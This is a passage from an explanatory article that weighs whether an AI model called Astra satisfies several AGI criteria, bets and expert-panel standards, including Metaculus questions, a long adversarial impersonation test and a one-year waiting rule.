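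| Barnett's long adversarial test | Unknown | Interviews of at least two hours with expert judges | The day Astra passes |
| Majority of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Probably not met | Comparisons with professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, cost figures and a vote | The day a majority agrees |
| Agreement after a one-year wait | Too early to decide | A year of outside use, then a vote | Decision on 3 September 2027, possibly backdated to 3 September 2026 |

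The August date appears because Metaculus's original 2020 wording used the date of a system's first public description, and OpenAI had already warned about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August. The wording leaves unclear whether such a warning counts as a description of the model.

Astra could probably pass the exams and Winograd schemas in the Metaculus requirements easily, given that it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The verdict so far depends mostly on tests that OpenAI has little reason to run. Assembling the model car would be harder, because Astra would need a robot or some other way to handle the parts.

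Marcus's estimate of one or two tasks could be too low. The bet covers AI in general, not just Astra, so OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is also relevant. If mathematicians accept the proof, a panel might count it as a Nobel-calibre discovery. Astra's work translating the proof into a formal language is relevant to the proof-conversion task, but the amended bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20. Even if the panel accepted both, and Marcus had two different tasks in mind, the total would be four of the eight tasks Brundage needs.

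The best available evidence on the long adversarial test still comes from other models, and we can't predict from GPT-5's 15-minute games how Astra would do against experts for two hours. To run the test, OpenAI would have to let the testers use a version of Astra that would pose as a person. Of the gaps in the table, this one would take the least work to fill, since a few dozen experts could run the test in a week.

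Astra is much further from meeting the panel's standard. The standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one clear failure is enough to rule Astra out, and Astra's results in customer service and business workflows make several failures likely. The experts gave their forecasts in the spring, before Astra came out, and may have changed them considerably since. But their median forecast would have had to move more than two decades earlier for a majority to agree that Astra meets the standard.

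That standard also excludes systems that nobody can buy. Brockman thought the model after Astra might be the one to cross most people's threshold, but OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Live Science reports. The internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof wasn't on sale either, so neither model could count even if it were AGI.

A one-year wait that began at the launch would end on 3 September 2027. If it began when paying customers and developers could use Astra, it would end a little later, because OpenAI first gave the model to selected organisations and promised wider access "in the coming days". Somebody would also have to keep testing the same version of Astra after most researchers had moved on to newer models, and no panel has committed to doing this.
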